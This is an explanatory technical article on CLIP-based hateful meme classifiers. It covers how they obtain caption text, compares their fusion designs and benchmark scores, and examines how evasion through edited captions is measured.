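# Edited caption text as evasion of CLIP-based hateful meme classifiers

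## How does a hateful meme classifier get its text, and what counts as evading it?

A hateful meme classifier is a program that estimates whether a picture and the words on it together amount to hate speech. Social media companies want these programs because people cannot check every post by hand. Since 2021, many published classifiers have relied on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. Someone can sometimes evade classifiers of this general type by slightly altering the words on a meme while keeping the message the same for human readers.

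A widely used definition, from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), describes hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Such attacks include calling people inferior, comparing them to animals and calling for their exclusion. Insulting a celebrity does not count unless the insult targets one of those characteristics.

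Their best-known example is mild on purpose. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a photograph of a skunk is just a photograph of a skunk. Put the sentence over the skunk and it becomes an insult to whoever "you" is. A program that has only the words has nothing to go on, and neither does a program that has only the animal. The words drawn on the picture are the meme's caption. (Elsewhere in computer vision a caption is a description of a picture, which is exactly what the skunk's caption fails to be.)

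### Embeddings and CLIP

To compare a picture with a sentence, a program must first convert both into numbers. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the input's embedding. An embedding can be thought of as a position in a space of several hundred dimensions, where inputs that the training treated as alike are close together.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's two encoders side by side, one for images and one for text, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text, which gives N × N similarities. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Training then adjusts both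 encoders so that the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false ones less so. For image *i*, the quantity to make small is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image *i* and text *j*, and τ is a scaling number that training also sets. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text among all the texts in the batch. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all the images. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each right answer had 32,767 rivals.

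CLIP's training rewards the encoders for matching pictures to the words that accompany them on the web, which mostly describe the picture. Nothing in this training concerns hate. Kumar and Nandakumar (2022) point out in *Hate-CLIPper* that the image and text of a hateful meme often do not mean the same thing, so CLIP's similarity score can't serve as a hate score by itself, and someone has to train a classifier on top of CLIP.

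### One meme, two ways in

Hate-CLIPper, the detector that Kumar and Nandakumar built, is a typical example. A person posting the skunk meme supplies only an image file. On a live platform, optical character recognition (OCR) software must first convert the caption in the image into a string of characters. The string goes to CLIP's text encoder, which lower-cases it, splits it into tokens (common words whole, rarer ones in fragments) and returns an embedding. The image file, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, goes to the image encoder, which returns a second embedding.

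Hate-CLIPper leaves both encoders as OpenAI trained them and sends each embedding through a small trainable layer that adapts it to memes. A fusion step then combines the two embeddings. Fusion designs vary, and the choice affects how well the classifier works. *GatedCLIP* (2026) reports that averaging the embeddings and adding one linear layer did no better than guessing. After fusion, a few more layers turn the combined vector into a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and every meme that scores above it counts as hateful.

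According to Kumar and Nandakumar, the skunk meme is hateful because it combines "skunk" in the picture with "you" in the caption, in the context of "smell". An edit that garbles "you" or "smell" before it reaches the text encoder removes the caption's part of that combination, even though the skunk is still visible.

This detector receives the caption twice. In the text path, OCR extracts the caption as a string and passes it to the text encoder. In the pixel path, the image encoder receives the caption as part of the picture, because the letters are still on the skunk image. The pixel path can convey some of the caption's wording, since Radford and colleagues noticed that CLIP's image encoder picks up a primitive ability to read during training.

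An edit need not affect the image and the text string equally, which makes experiments harder to compare. A person posting a meme controls only the image file. Redrawing the caption changes the pixels, but it changes the string only if the OCR output changes. A researcher whose dataset supplies the string can edit it and leave the picture alone. *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) tested text edits this way on detectors older than CLIP, giving them a damaged string with an intact picture. *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) altered the image instead and used OCR to extract the string, which is closer to what happens on a platform.

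OCR makes many errors even on unaltered memes. In *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026) ran three common OCR programs on memes about COVID-19 and US politics. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words in the reference text) was 0.52 for PaddleOCR, 0.55 for EasyOCR and 0.81 for Tesseract. These rates may be somewhat too high because, according to Aggarwal and colleagues, the reference text for the COVID-19 memes itself came from Google's OCR service, so some of the "errors" could be disagreements between two programs. Still, MOMENTA, a 2021 detector that uses CLIP embeddings, performed worse with OCR text. On a three-way harmfulness task, its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 52.1 with the supplied text and 40.8 with PaddleOCR's output.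 Results based on supplied transcriptions therefore overstate how well a detector performs when it relies on OCR, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Much of the research uses supplied transcriptions because of how its main dataset was built. Kiela and colleagues, at Facebook AI, started with more than a million images from public US social media groups. Removing duplicates and non-memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that were violent, sexual or otherwise broke the rules, along with any that contained slurs, since a slur is hateful whatever the picture, which left about 46,000.

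The annotators rebuilt these memes over licensed stock photographs from Getty Images, keeping the meaning, and dropped a meme if they found no suitable photograph. Their tool recorded the caption as text, so each of the resulting 10,000 memes comes with a clean transcription, and the task as Kiela and colleagues set it requires no OCR. The image files still have the caption drawn on them, so a classifier can also read it from the pixels.

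Next the annotators made benign confounders. For each meme that the raters had found hateful, they looked for a minimal replacement picture, and separately a minimal replacement caption, that would make it harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the insult back into a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "Skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a remark about skunks. The picture was hateful on its own if no new caption worked, and the caption was usually at fault if no new picture did. Almost all the memes with hate in only one part had it in the caption. Kiela and colleagues call the version with roses an image confounder, but Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, call it a text confounder because both versions have the same text.

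The point of the exercise is that a program with access to the caption alone must give the skunk and the roses the same score, and so gets one of them wrong. The test set of 1,000 memes leans heavily on such cases:

| Type of meme | Share of test set | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% | hateful |
| Hateful in picture or caption alone | 10% | hateful |
| Confounder with a new caption | 20% | harmless |
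| Confounder with a new picture | 20% | harmless |
| Other harmless memes | 10% | harmless |

The training set has a different mix. Lippe and colleagues count 1,300 memes in it that are hateful only when the image and text are combined, and 1,750 whose image or text is hateful by itself. More than half of the hateful training examples can therefore lead a detector to rely on a single input, most often the caption.

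Trained annotators classified 84.7% of the test memes correctly, with batches ranging from 83% to 87%. The best original baseline, a version of the vision-and-language model VisualBERT, got 69.47%. (Some papers from 2020 give 64.73%, the figure in the first version of the dataset paper.) The recommended measure is AUROC, the probability that a random hateful meme scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale that most of these papers use. On that scale, the best baseline scored 75.44, a text-only model 69.00, and the two image-only models 53.71 and 57.74.

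Scores on this dataset rose quickly. DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the page for the 2020 competition, reports over 3,000 participants and top-five scores of 79 to 84 on a new test set. To make that set harder, the organisers chose confounders that a VisualBERT model got wrong for about a third of the 2,000 memes. On the original test set, Hate-CLIPper reached 85.8, and *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 87.0.

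Kumar and Nandakumar are too generous in describing their result as better than human, because they base the comparison on the human AUROC of 82.65. *MemeTAG* (2026) reports an AUROC of 82.17 on the same dataset, close to the human figure, but its accuracy, which measures the verdicts a platform acts on, is 74.10%, about ten points below people's. The gap is probably smaller on AUROC because that metric rewards fine differences between scores, and a person who answers only "hateful" or "not hateful" doesn't provide any.

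### What counts as evasion

An edit counts as evasion if it meets three conditions: the detector correctly called the original meme hateful, people still read the same message after the edit, and the detector now calls the meme harmless. For the second condition, Evtimov and colleagues require that the meme keep its original meaning "as judged by human users". Counting altered letters can't settle this, since one changed letter can make a different word, while a dozen odd-looking ones may leave a sentence legible. Evtimov and colleagues describe their heaviest random edits as ones that "fully disrupt the text". Readers would no longer get the insult from a meme with a caption like that, so a detector that passed it would not have missed much.

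Replacing the skunk's caption with the remark about skunks may also change a detector's verdict from "hateful" to "harmless", but the new verdict is correct because the edited meme is harmless. Some researchers make such edits as a remedy. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system that replaces the hateful picture or caption, after which at least three people judge whether the result is hateful. The system succeeds if they decide it isn't, whereas an edit counts as successful evasion only if people would still judge the meme hateful.

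A detector has to pass both tests, but passing one makes it harder to pass the other. A detector that ignored captions would be unaffected by any caption edit, but it would fail on the confounders.

### Counting the misses

Suppose a test set has 50 hateful and 50 harmless memes, and a detector gets 40 of each right. An experimenter edits all 100 captions without changing what they mean. The detector then misses 12 of the 40 hateful memes it used to catch, and catches 2 of the 10 it used to miss. It also flags 2 of the 40 harmless memes it used to pass, and passes 6 of the 10 it used to flag.

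| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Miss rate (hateful memes passed) | 20% | 40% |
| False alarms (harmless memes flagged) | 20% | 12% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Flip rate | – | 17.5% |

Accuracy fell by six points while the miss rate doubled. The edits lowered most scores, which let hateful memes through but also removed some false alarms, and accuracy combines the two effects. On a balanced test set, accuracy equals 1 − (*m* + *f*)/2, where *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, so the same drop in accuracy can accompany many different changes in *m*. On a platform where one meme in a hundred is hateful, a detector that missed every hateful meme and raised no false alarms would still be 99% accurate.

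The flip rate is Evtimov and colleagues' measure. For a detector *f*, memes $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and edited versions $x_i^{\text{adv}}$, it is

$$\frac{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(x_i^{\text{adv}})\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i)=y_i\}}$$

In the example this is 14 of 80, or 17.5%. It sensibly leaves out memes that the detector got wrong before the edit, but it counts errors in both directions. Of the 40 hateful memes the detector originally caught, 12 escaped after the edit, or 30%. A reader couldn't work out that rate from the 17.5% alone.

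Aggarwal and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A class's F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of memes correctly put in the class, FP the number wrongly put in it and FN the number wrongly left out. After the edits, F1 is 60/86, or 0.70, for the hateful class and 88/114, or 0.77, for the harmless class. Like accuracy, macro-F1 combines misses with false alarms, so a ten-point fall does not mean that ten more hateful memes in every hundred got through.

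AUROC can stay the same even when edited captions evade the detector. For example, a detector might give three hateful memes scores of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.40, and two harmless ones 0.55 and 0.25. The hateful meme scores higher in five of the six pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one hateful meme. If an edit to every caption lowers every score by 0.2, the order and the AUROC don't change, but the detector misses two of the three hateful memes.

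## How do CLIP-based detectors combine the words and the picture?

CLIP-based detectors differ mainly in the fusion step, where they combine the skunk in the picture with the "you" in the caption. Most, like Hate-CLIPper, keep CLIP's two encoders frozen, so training on memes does not change them. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (Tzelepi and Mezaris, 2025) describes this as common practice, with small trainable layers, called projections, after each encoder. The Hateful Memes Challenge has only 8,500 training memes, which is very few for adjusting encoders that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. When Kumar and Nandakumar unfroze the encoders in Hate-CLIPper, the AUROC fell below 63. *A CLIP-Based Siamese Approach for Meme Classification* (Huertas-Tato, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) also reports no improvement from unfreezing all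 of CLIP.

In the formulas below, $p_i$ and $p_t$ are the projected embeddings of the image and the caption, each a list of *n* numbers. In Hate-CLIPper, *n* is 1,024.

### Concatenation and the XOR problem

The simplest fusion writes one list after the other, giving a vector $[p_i, p_t]$ of length 2*n*. If a single layer of weights follows, the score is

$$s = w_i \cdot p_i + w_t \cdot p_t + b$$

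which is an image part plus a caption part plus a constant. Such a score can do better on confounders than one might expect. Say the skunk contributes 1 and the roses 0, "Love the way you smell today" contributes 1 and the remark about skunks 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The hateful meme scores 2 and each confounder scores 1, so all three verdicts are right, although nothing in the formula looks at the combination. A hateful meme and its two confounders, the unit from which Kiela and colleagues built their dataset, therefore don't force a detector to model any interaction.

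A problem arises if the fourth pairing is hateful too. For example, if the second caption is "You smell nothing like this", it is an insult over a picture of roses but reassuring over a skunk.

| Caption | Over a skunk | Over roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | hateful | harmless |
| "You smell nothing like this" | harmless | hateful |

No additive score can classify all four memes correctly. The two hateful memes together use each picture once and each caption once, and so do the two harmless ones, so both pairs must have the same total score. But if both hateful memes scored above the threshold *T* and both harmless ones scored at or below it, the hateful pair would total more than 2*T* and the harmless pair at most 2*T*. This is the exclusive or (XOR) pattern, in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two things has changed, except that here the answer is yes if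 neither or both have.

The limit applies to additive scores, and a classifier that concatenates the embeddings can avoid it by using a hidden layer. Suppose *x* is 1 for the skunk and −1 for the roses, and *y* is 1 for one caption and −1 for the other. One hidden unit computes max(0, *x* + *y*) and another computes max(0, −*x* − *y*). Their sum is 2 for both hateful memes and 0 for both harmless ones. Two units are enough, but the classifier has to learn them from examples. The case for multiplying the embeddings is that it needs no hidden layer, since the product *xy* is 1 for the hateful memes and −1 for the harmless ones.

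The argument holds less strictly for CLIP because the image encoder also receives the caption. The image part for "skunk" can therefore differ between the two captions, and to the extent that it does, even an additive score may avoid the problem.

### Attention in MOMENTA

*MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) introduced what Tzelepi and Mezaris call the first CLIP-based method for this task. It detects harm, which is broader than hate and includes damage to the reputation of a politician or a company. It gets the caption text from Google's OCR service in both training and use.

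MOMENTA adds features from other models to CLIP's embeddings. Google's image service finds faces and objects in the picture, and VGG-19, an older image network, encodes the cropped regions. The same service suggests names and topics for the picture, such as "Joe Biden", and the language model DistilBERT encodes those. Attention layers merge the encoded regions with CLIP's image embedding, and the encoded names and topics with CLIP's text embedding, so the text side of the detector also carries some information about the picture. This produces two vectors of 512 numbers each, $F_I$ for the image side and $F_T$ for the text side.

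For the fusion, a few layers compute two attention scores, $a_v$ for the image and $a_t$ for the text, which add up to 1. The combined vector is

$$F = w_1(1 + a_v)\,F_I + w_2(1 + a_t)\,F_T$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are trained numbers that stay the same for every meme. With attention scores of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the multipliers are 1.3 and 1.7. They always lie between 1 and 2. Attention can therefore double the caption's weight relative to the picture's, or halve it, but it cannot switch the caption off, even if the OCR output is nonsense. The formula is still a sum. Interaction can enter only through the attention scores, which vary from meme to meme, and through the layers that follow.

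Pramanick and colleagues tested the attention step by replacing it with concatenation. Accuracy on the two-way task fell from 83.8% to 80.8% on COVID-19 memes and from 89.8% to 86.2% on US politics memes. The extra features mattered more, since CLIP without the regions and names got 74.2% on the COVID-19 memes. The attention step alone may not help on other data. Kumar and Nandakumar tried it on the Hateful Memes Challenge without the extra features, and it did no better than concatenation.

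### Products in Hate-CLIPper

Kumar and Nandakumar's own design multiplies the embeddings. The outer product of $p_i$ and $p_t$ is a table that contains every image number times every caption number:

$$R = p_i \otimes p_t, \qquad R_{jk} = p_{i,j}\, p_{t,k}$$

If one dimension of the image embedding responded to skunks and one dimension of the caption embedding responded to "you", a single cell of the table would be large only when both were present. Real dimensions rarely match single concepts this neatly. Cross-fusion passes the whole table to the classifier. The table has over a million cells (1,024 × 1,024), so the classifier needs about 1.1 billion weights. Align-fusion needs fewer weights because it keeps only the table's diagonal, the 1,024 products of each image number with the caption number in the same position.

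A toy version with two dimensions shows the steps. Take $p_i = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $p_t = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.48 & 0.64 \\ 0.36 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the diagonal is (0.48, 0.48). Both vectors have length 1, so the sum of the diagonal, 0.96, is the cosine between them, CLIP's similarity measure. A classifier is free to weight the two entries differently. With weights (−1, 3) and a bias of −0.5, it computes

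$$-0.48 + 1.44 - 0.5 = 0.46$$

and the usual squashing function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, turns 0.46 into a score of about 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5 the meme counts as hateful.

Suppose an edit to the caption moves $p_t$ to (0.8, 0.6). The diagonal becomes (0.64, 0.36), the weighted sum is −0.06, and the score drops to about 0.49, so the detector lets the meme through. The cosine has risen to 1, which means that by CLIP's measure the caption now matches the picture perfectly. The hate score and the matching score can therefore move in opposite directions, even though both are built from the same products.

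In principle, align-fusion loses nothing by keeping only the diagonal. Each diagonal entry multiplies a weighted sum of CLIP's image numbers by a weighted sum of its caption numbers, with the projection weights learned in training. The caption embedding has 768 numbers in the version of CLIP used here, so by a standard result in linear algebra, 768 such products are enough to reproduce any single layer of weights over all the pairs. Align-fusion has 1,024.

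To find out what the products respond to, Kumar and Nandakumar sorted hateful memes into 15 clusters according to which cells of *R* pushed the verdict towards "hateful". Three of the clusters they describe each had a recognisable theme. One of these, about death, included memes with death only in the picture and others with death only in the caption. Other clusters had no clear theme. The authors judged the themes by eye, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

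### Does multiplying help?

Kumar and Nandakumar compared the fusion methods on the same frozen CLIP encoders, using the dataset's supplied transcriptions. They also varied the number of layers between the fusion step and the output. These are the AUROC scores on the original test set of 1,000 memes:

| Fusion | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 79.87 | 83.73 | 83.80 | 83.29 |
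| MOMENTA-style attention | 80.15 | 82.00 | 83.35 | 82.40 |
| Cross-fusion | 85.12 | 82.66 | – | – |
| Align-fusion | 85.46 | 85.80 | 85.46 | 84.88 |

The pattern roughly fits the XOR argument. Extra layers raise concatenation's score by almost four points but barely change that of align-fusion, which has the products from the start. Even the one-layer version of concatenation has a hidden layer, so it could represent XOR. The difference seems to be how easily it learns to do so from 8,500 memes.

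The best align-fusion version beats the best cross-fusion version by only two points. With 1,000 memes, the sampling error is about 1.2 points for a single AUROC near 85, and somewhat less for the difference between two detectors tested on the same memes. The table also gives one figure per design, not an average over several runs. But align-fusion is also ahead on the separate development set of 500 memes, where its best version scores 81.55 and cross-fusion's best scores 79.02. I would not read much into cross-fusion's drop with three layers, because it has to fit so many weights to so few memes.

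The gain also depends on the data. On a set of propaganda memes, align-fusion and concatenation scored about the same (88.7 and 88.9 on micro-F1, which is pooled over all labels), and on Tamil memes neither kind of product did better than concatenation. Kumar and Nandakumar suspect that CLIP's text encoder had not been trained on Tamil in Latin letters, so its embeddings of those captions did not line up with the images. Huertas-Tato and colleagues made a similar comparison using a detector that concatenates the two embeddings, their product and their absolute difference. On the Hateful Memes data, concatenation alone scored 71.90 and adding the product raised this to 79.28, while adding only the difference lowered it slightly. The product added over 15 points on memes about US politics and less than one on memes about COVID-19. Their concatenation baseline is far below Kumar and Nandakumar's,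 so it was probably less well tuned, and two points is the safer estimate of what the product adds on the Hateful Memes data.

Kumar and Nandakumar also make the broader claim that detecting hateful memes calls for intermediate fusion, which combines the embeddings after separate encoders have produced them. In early fusion, one network processes the words and the image features together. Their evidence is that Hate-CLIPper scored 85.8, while the best early-fusion baseline, VisualBERT, scored 75.44. But VisualBERT does not have CLIP's encoders, and the choice of encoders greatly affects the score. With other encoders, Kumar and Nandakumar's own design scored below 59, far worse than VisualBERT.

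Two of the 2020 baselines allow a fairer comparison of early and intermediate fusion, because both combine the language model BERT with the image network ResNet-152. MMBT-Grid, which uses early fusion, scored 69.49, slightly higher than the 67.77 scored by Concat BERT, which uses intermediate fusion. Hate-CLIPper's results are good evidence for using CLIP's encoders and fair evidence for multiplying text and image features together, but they don't establish at what stage a detector should combine the words and the picture.

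### Turning the picture into a word: ISSUES

Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, moved part of the meeting into the text encoder. CLIP's text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token of the caption. Their detector, ISSUES, adds one more vector, a "pseudo-word" that stands for the picture. A network φ, which four of the five authors had trained for an earlier paper on image search, computes it from CLIP's image embedding:

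$$v_* = \varphi(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the image embedding before projection. For the skunk meme, the text encoder then receives "a photo of", the pseudo-word, and "love the way you smell today" as a single sequence. Because the encoder processes the tokens together, its output can already reflect the combination.

CLIP and φ stay frozen. The first stage of training adjusts the image projection, as in Hate-CLIPper. The second adjusts the text-side projections together with the Combiner, a small network that fuses the two embeddings. For the Hateful Memes data, the caption is the supplied transcription.

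Burbi and colleagues tested ISSUES and several simpler designs on the competition's 2,000-meme test set:

| Design | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLIP text embedding only | 63.43 |
| CLIP image embedding only | 81.35 |
| Sum of the two embeddings | 82.92 |
| Text embedding with the pseudo-word | 83.31 |
| Hate-CLIPper | 84.36 |
| ISSUES | 85.51 |

The Combiner, the two-stage training and the pseudo-word each added less than half a point to Hate-CLIPper's score. On COVID-19 memes, ISSUES had a higher AUROC than Hate-CLIPper (92.83 against 91.87) but lower accuracy (81.64% against 83.90%).

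The image-only score in this table is surprisingly high. The text path and all the fusion methods add only about four points to it. The image embedding also includes information from the caption, because the caption is part of the image's pixels.

The score for the sum also casts doubt on the near-chance result for averaging in *GatedCLIP*. An average is half a sum, and both papers used CLIP embeddings, yet summing gave an AUROC of 82.92 and averaging gave 49. Averaging itself is very unlikely to be the cause, and the layers on top, or the way they were trained, are more likely. The gated fusion that *GatedCLIP* proposes instead reached 66 on the validation set, well below what Burbi and colleagues got from the image embedding alone.

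### MemeCLIP and later designs

Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, went back to the simple product of align-fusion and changed the parts around it. Both CLIP encoders stay frozen. After each projection comes an adapter, a small trainable network *A*, and the detector blends the adapter's output with its input:

$$F = \alpha\,A(p) + (1 - \alpha)\,p$$

The constant α sets how far the adapter can move the embedding away from the projected version, which limits overfitting on small datasets. MemeCLIP then multiplies the blended image and caption vectors position by position, as in align-fusion, and passes the result through one more linear layer. Finally, it compares only the direction of the resulting vector with a trained direction for each class, "hateful" and "not hateful". The class directions start as CLIP text embeddings of short phrases that name the classes.

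Shah and colleagues tested MemeCLIP on PrideMM, their own collection of 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. They extracted the captions with Google's OCR service and removed symbols and non-English characters before passing the text to the text encoder. For hate detection, MemeCLIP's AUROC was 84.52, against 84.17 for ISSUES and 83.12 for Hate-CLIPper. These are averages over three runs that varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the lead over ISSUES is too small to show that MemeCLIP is better. Concatenating the caption and image embeddings scored 80.47, so on this dataset adding the caption this way did not improve on the image embedding alone, which scored 80.53.

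Newer detectors mostly use variations of these methods. *MemeTAG* uses the same position-by-position product and adds a training task, which is to predict from the fused vector a summary of ten keywords that a vision-language model wrote about the image. *DARC-CLIP* (2026) uses cross-attention, in which features from one input determine the weights on features from the other, and reports an F1 score 6.8 points above MemeCLIP's for hate detection on PrideMM.

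Tzelepi and Mezaris returned to plain concatenation but changed the inputs. They gave each meme's image and caption to MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts pictures and text, and asked it for ten descriptions of the meme and ten emotions it might evoke. The classifier receives four concatenated CLIP embeddings: the image, the caption, the averaged descriptions and the averaged emotions. MiniGPT-4 has already combined the picture and the words, so the fusion step has less to combine. However, the caption is part of MiniGPT-4's instructions, so a garbled caption could affect every embedding except the image's.

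The main designs compare as follows:

| Detector | How it fuses | What training changes | Source of the caption string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation baseline | one embedding after the other | projections, classifier | supplied transcription |
| MOMENTA | weighted sum with attention | attention and output layers | Google OCR |
| Hate-CLIPper | outer product or its diagonal | projections, classifier | supplied transcription |
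| ISSUES | pseudo-word, then Combiner | projections, Combiner, classifier | supplied transcription |
| MemeCLIP | position-by-position product | projections, adapters, classifier | cleaned Google OCR (PrideMM) |

### The best scores, and how far to trust them

The retrieval-guided method of Mei and colleagues (2023) keeps Hate-CLIPper's fusion and changes the training. Its score of 87.0 is still the highest for a CLIP-based classifier in the 2025 and 2026 comparisons. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists it ahead of Hate-CLIPper at 85.5 and a plain fine-tuned CLIP at 79.8. A large multimodal model, Qwen2-VL-7B, reached 91.1 in the 2025 comparison.

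Scores for the same detector differ widely from paper to paper:

| Source of the scores | Hate-CLIPper | MOMENTA | ISSUES | MemeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Nandakumar | 85.8 | 83.35 | – | – |
| Burbi and colleagues | 84.36 | – | 85.51 | – |
| Mei and colleagues, 2025 | 85.5 | 69.2 | – | – |
| *MemeTAG* | 76.46 | 62.66 | 79.03 | 81.68 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in setup. Burbi and colleagues used the competition's test set, and Kumar and Nandakumar's figure for MOMENTA is for its attention step alone, on a larger CLIP model than the original had. But Kumar and Nandakumar used the same test set as *MemeTAG*, and the two papers' figures for Hate-CLIPper still differ by more than nine points, over four times the gap that Kumar and Nandakumar found between concatenation and align-fusion. *MemeTAG* also reports 61.34 for VisualBERT, compared with 75.44 in the original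 paper, so its baselines were probably poorly trained, and its own score of 82.17 is weaker evidence of progress than it appears.

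## Can CLIP's image encoder read the caption by itself?

CLIP's image encoder can read the caption well enough that a classifier that isn't given the caption as text can compete with detectors that are. The evidence is strongest for single printed words and less direct for whole captions. The earliest evidence for whole captions comes from the paper that introduced CLIP.

### The linear probe

Radford and colleagues tested their image encoders with linear probes. They ran each training image through the frozen encoder and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting vectors. A logistic regression only turns a weighted sum of a vector's entries into a probability, so it cannot read the caption itself. If the probe succeeds, the information must already be in the vector in an accessible form.

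For hateful memes, they trained the probe on the 8,500 training memes and tested it on the 500 development memes. The probe received the images without the transcriptions. For a second test, they rendered sentences from film reviews as black text on a white background, and the probe had to classify each as positive or negative. They repeated both tests with 56 other image models, many of them trained to sort photographs into object categories.

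| Test | CLIP image features | Best of 56 other models | Best 2021 model with the text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes, AUROC | 77.3 | 58.6 | 78.0 |
| Sentiment of drawn sentences, accuracy | 80.5% | 59.0% | 97.5% |

The sampling error with 500 memes is about two points, so chance cannot explain a gap of almost 19. Lippe and colleagues' detector, which scored 78.0, received both the image and the transcription. Kumar and Nandakumar list a score of 65.05 on the same memes for BERT, which received only the clean transcription. They also list 73.4 for an image model called SEER. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) explains that this classifier combined SEER's image features with BERT's features for the caption, so its score is not a second image-only success.

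### Is it reading?

The confounders are one reason to think it can. To a classifier that can't read, a picture of a skunk captioned with an insult looks almost the same as one captioned with a remark about skunks. According to *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022), the development set has the same mix as the test set, so 40% of its harmless memes are a hateful meme's picture with a new caption. A classifier that couldn't read would do no better than chance at ranking these below the hateful memes.

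That still leaves room for a high score. Suppose such a classifier ranked every other harmless meme correctly. Its AUROC would be about

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

which is above CLIP's 77.3. The assumption is far too generous, since it requires the classifier to recognise from the roses alone that a meme is harmless. But it means that the score doesn't prove reading by itself. The argument also depends on how badly the other 56 models did with the same images.

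Those models differ from CLIP in more than reading. CLIP learned from text that names people, religions and places, while many of the others learned from fixed lists of objects. A classifier that recognises a politician or a headscarf has more useful information than one that recognises only a "person". Size is a less likely explanation, because the probe on CLIP's version of ResNet-50, one of its smallest encoders, scored 65.7 and beat all 56. Quirks of the training memes can't explain everything either, because CLIP scored 63.3 with no training on memes, just by comparing each image with a phrase for each class.

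The drawn sentences are better evidence of reading because the images contain only letters. The best other model's 59.0% roughly indicates how well a classifier can do using cues such as sentence length. CLIP's 80.5% is about what a simple text model achieves by averaging word vectors, ignoring word order. So the encoder captures which words are present, but it could reach this score without representing how they fit together.

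CLIP's accuracy also varies with the kind of text. It got only 51.0% of photographed house numbers right, and Radford and colleagues found that it struggled with repeated characters and blurry images. On handwritten digits, CLIP without extra training scored 88.4%, below the 92.5% for logistic regression on raw pixels. It did best on digitally printed words, which is what most meme captions are. Captions that look less like ordinary print may well be harder for it to read.

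Burbi and colleagues also attribute their image-only score of 81.35 to the encoder's ability to interpret the overlaid text. Painting over the captions and measuring how far the score falls would test this more directly, but neither they nor Radford and colleagues report doing so.

### When the transcription is poor or missing

Because the pixel path doesn't use OCR, OCR errors can't affect it. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, compared the two paths using classifiers trained on the Hateful Memes data. They tested each classifier on 540 of Facebook's memes with the supplied transcription, on the same memes with OCR text from Tesseract, and on 540 memes from Pinterest with Tesseract text. These are the F1 scores for the hateful class:

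| Classifier | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Late fusion of text and image scores | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Older image network, image only | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP linear probe, image only | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The change in the string explains the fall from 0.408 to 0.320, since the memes, labels and classifier stayed the same. CLIP's first two scores have to be equal, because the probe never receives a string.

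On the Pinterest memes, the CLIP probe's F1 is barely above what a program would get by flagging every meme. Because 37% of the memes in each sample are hateful, that program would have a precision of 0.37 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.37/1.37, or 0.54. Kirk and colleagues describe the probe as generalising very well, and it does have the highest score in every column. But the older image network also improved on Pinterest, although it is close to chance on AUROC, so a stable or rising F1 here is weak evidence that a model can read the caption.

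The Pinterest labels are also noisy. Kirk and colleagues assigned them by search term, and when they checked 50 memes of each kind, 80% of those labeled hateful were hateful and 94% of the others were harmless. They used one of CLIP's smaller image encoders, so a larger one might have done better.

Breiteneder and colleagues withheld the caption string altogether. On COVID-19 memes sorted into three classes of harmfulness, MOMENTA's F1 fell from 52.1 to 16.6, while their own model's fell only from 54.2 to 51.1. Their model passes CLIP's image and caption embeddings separately through the same layers, then adds the two sets of class scores, so without a string it uses the image's scores alone.

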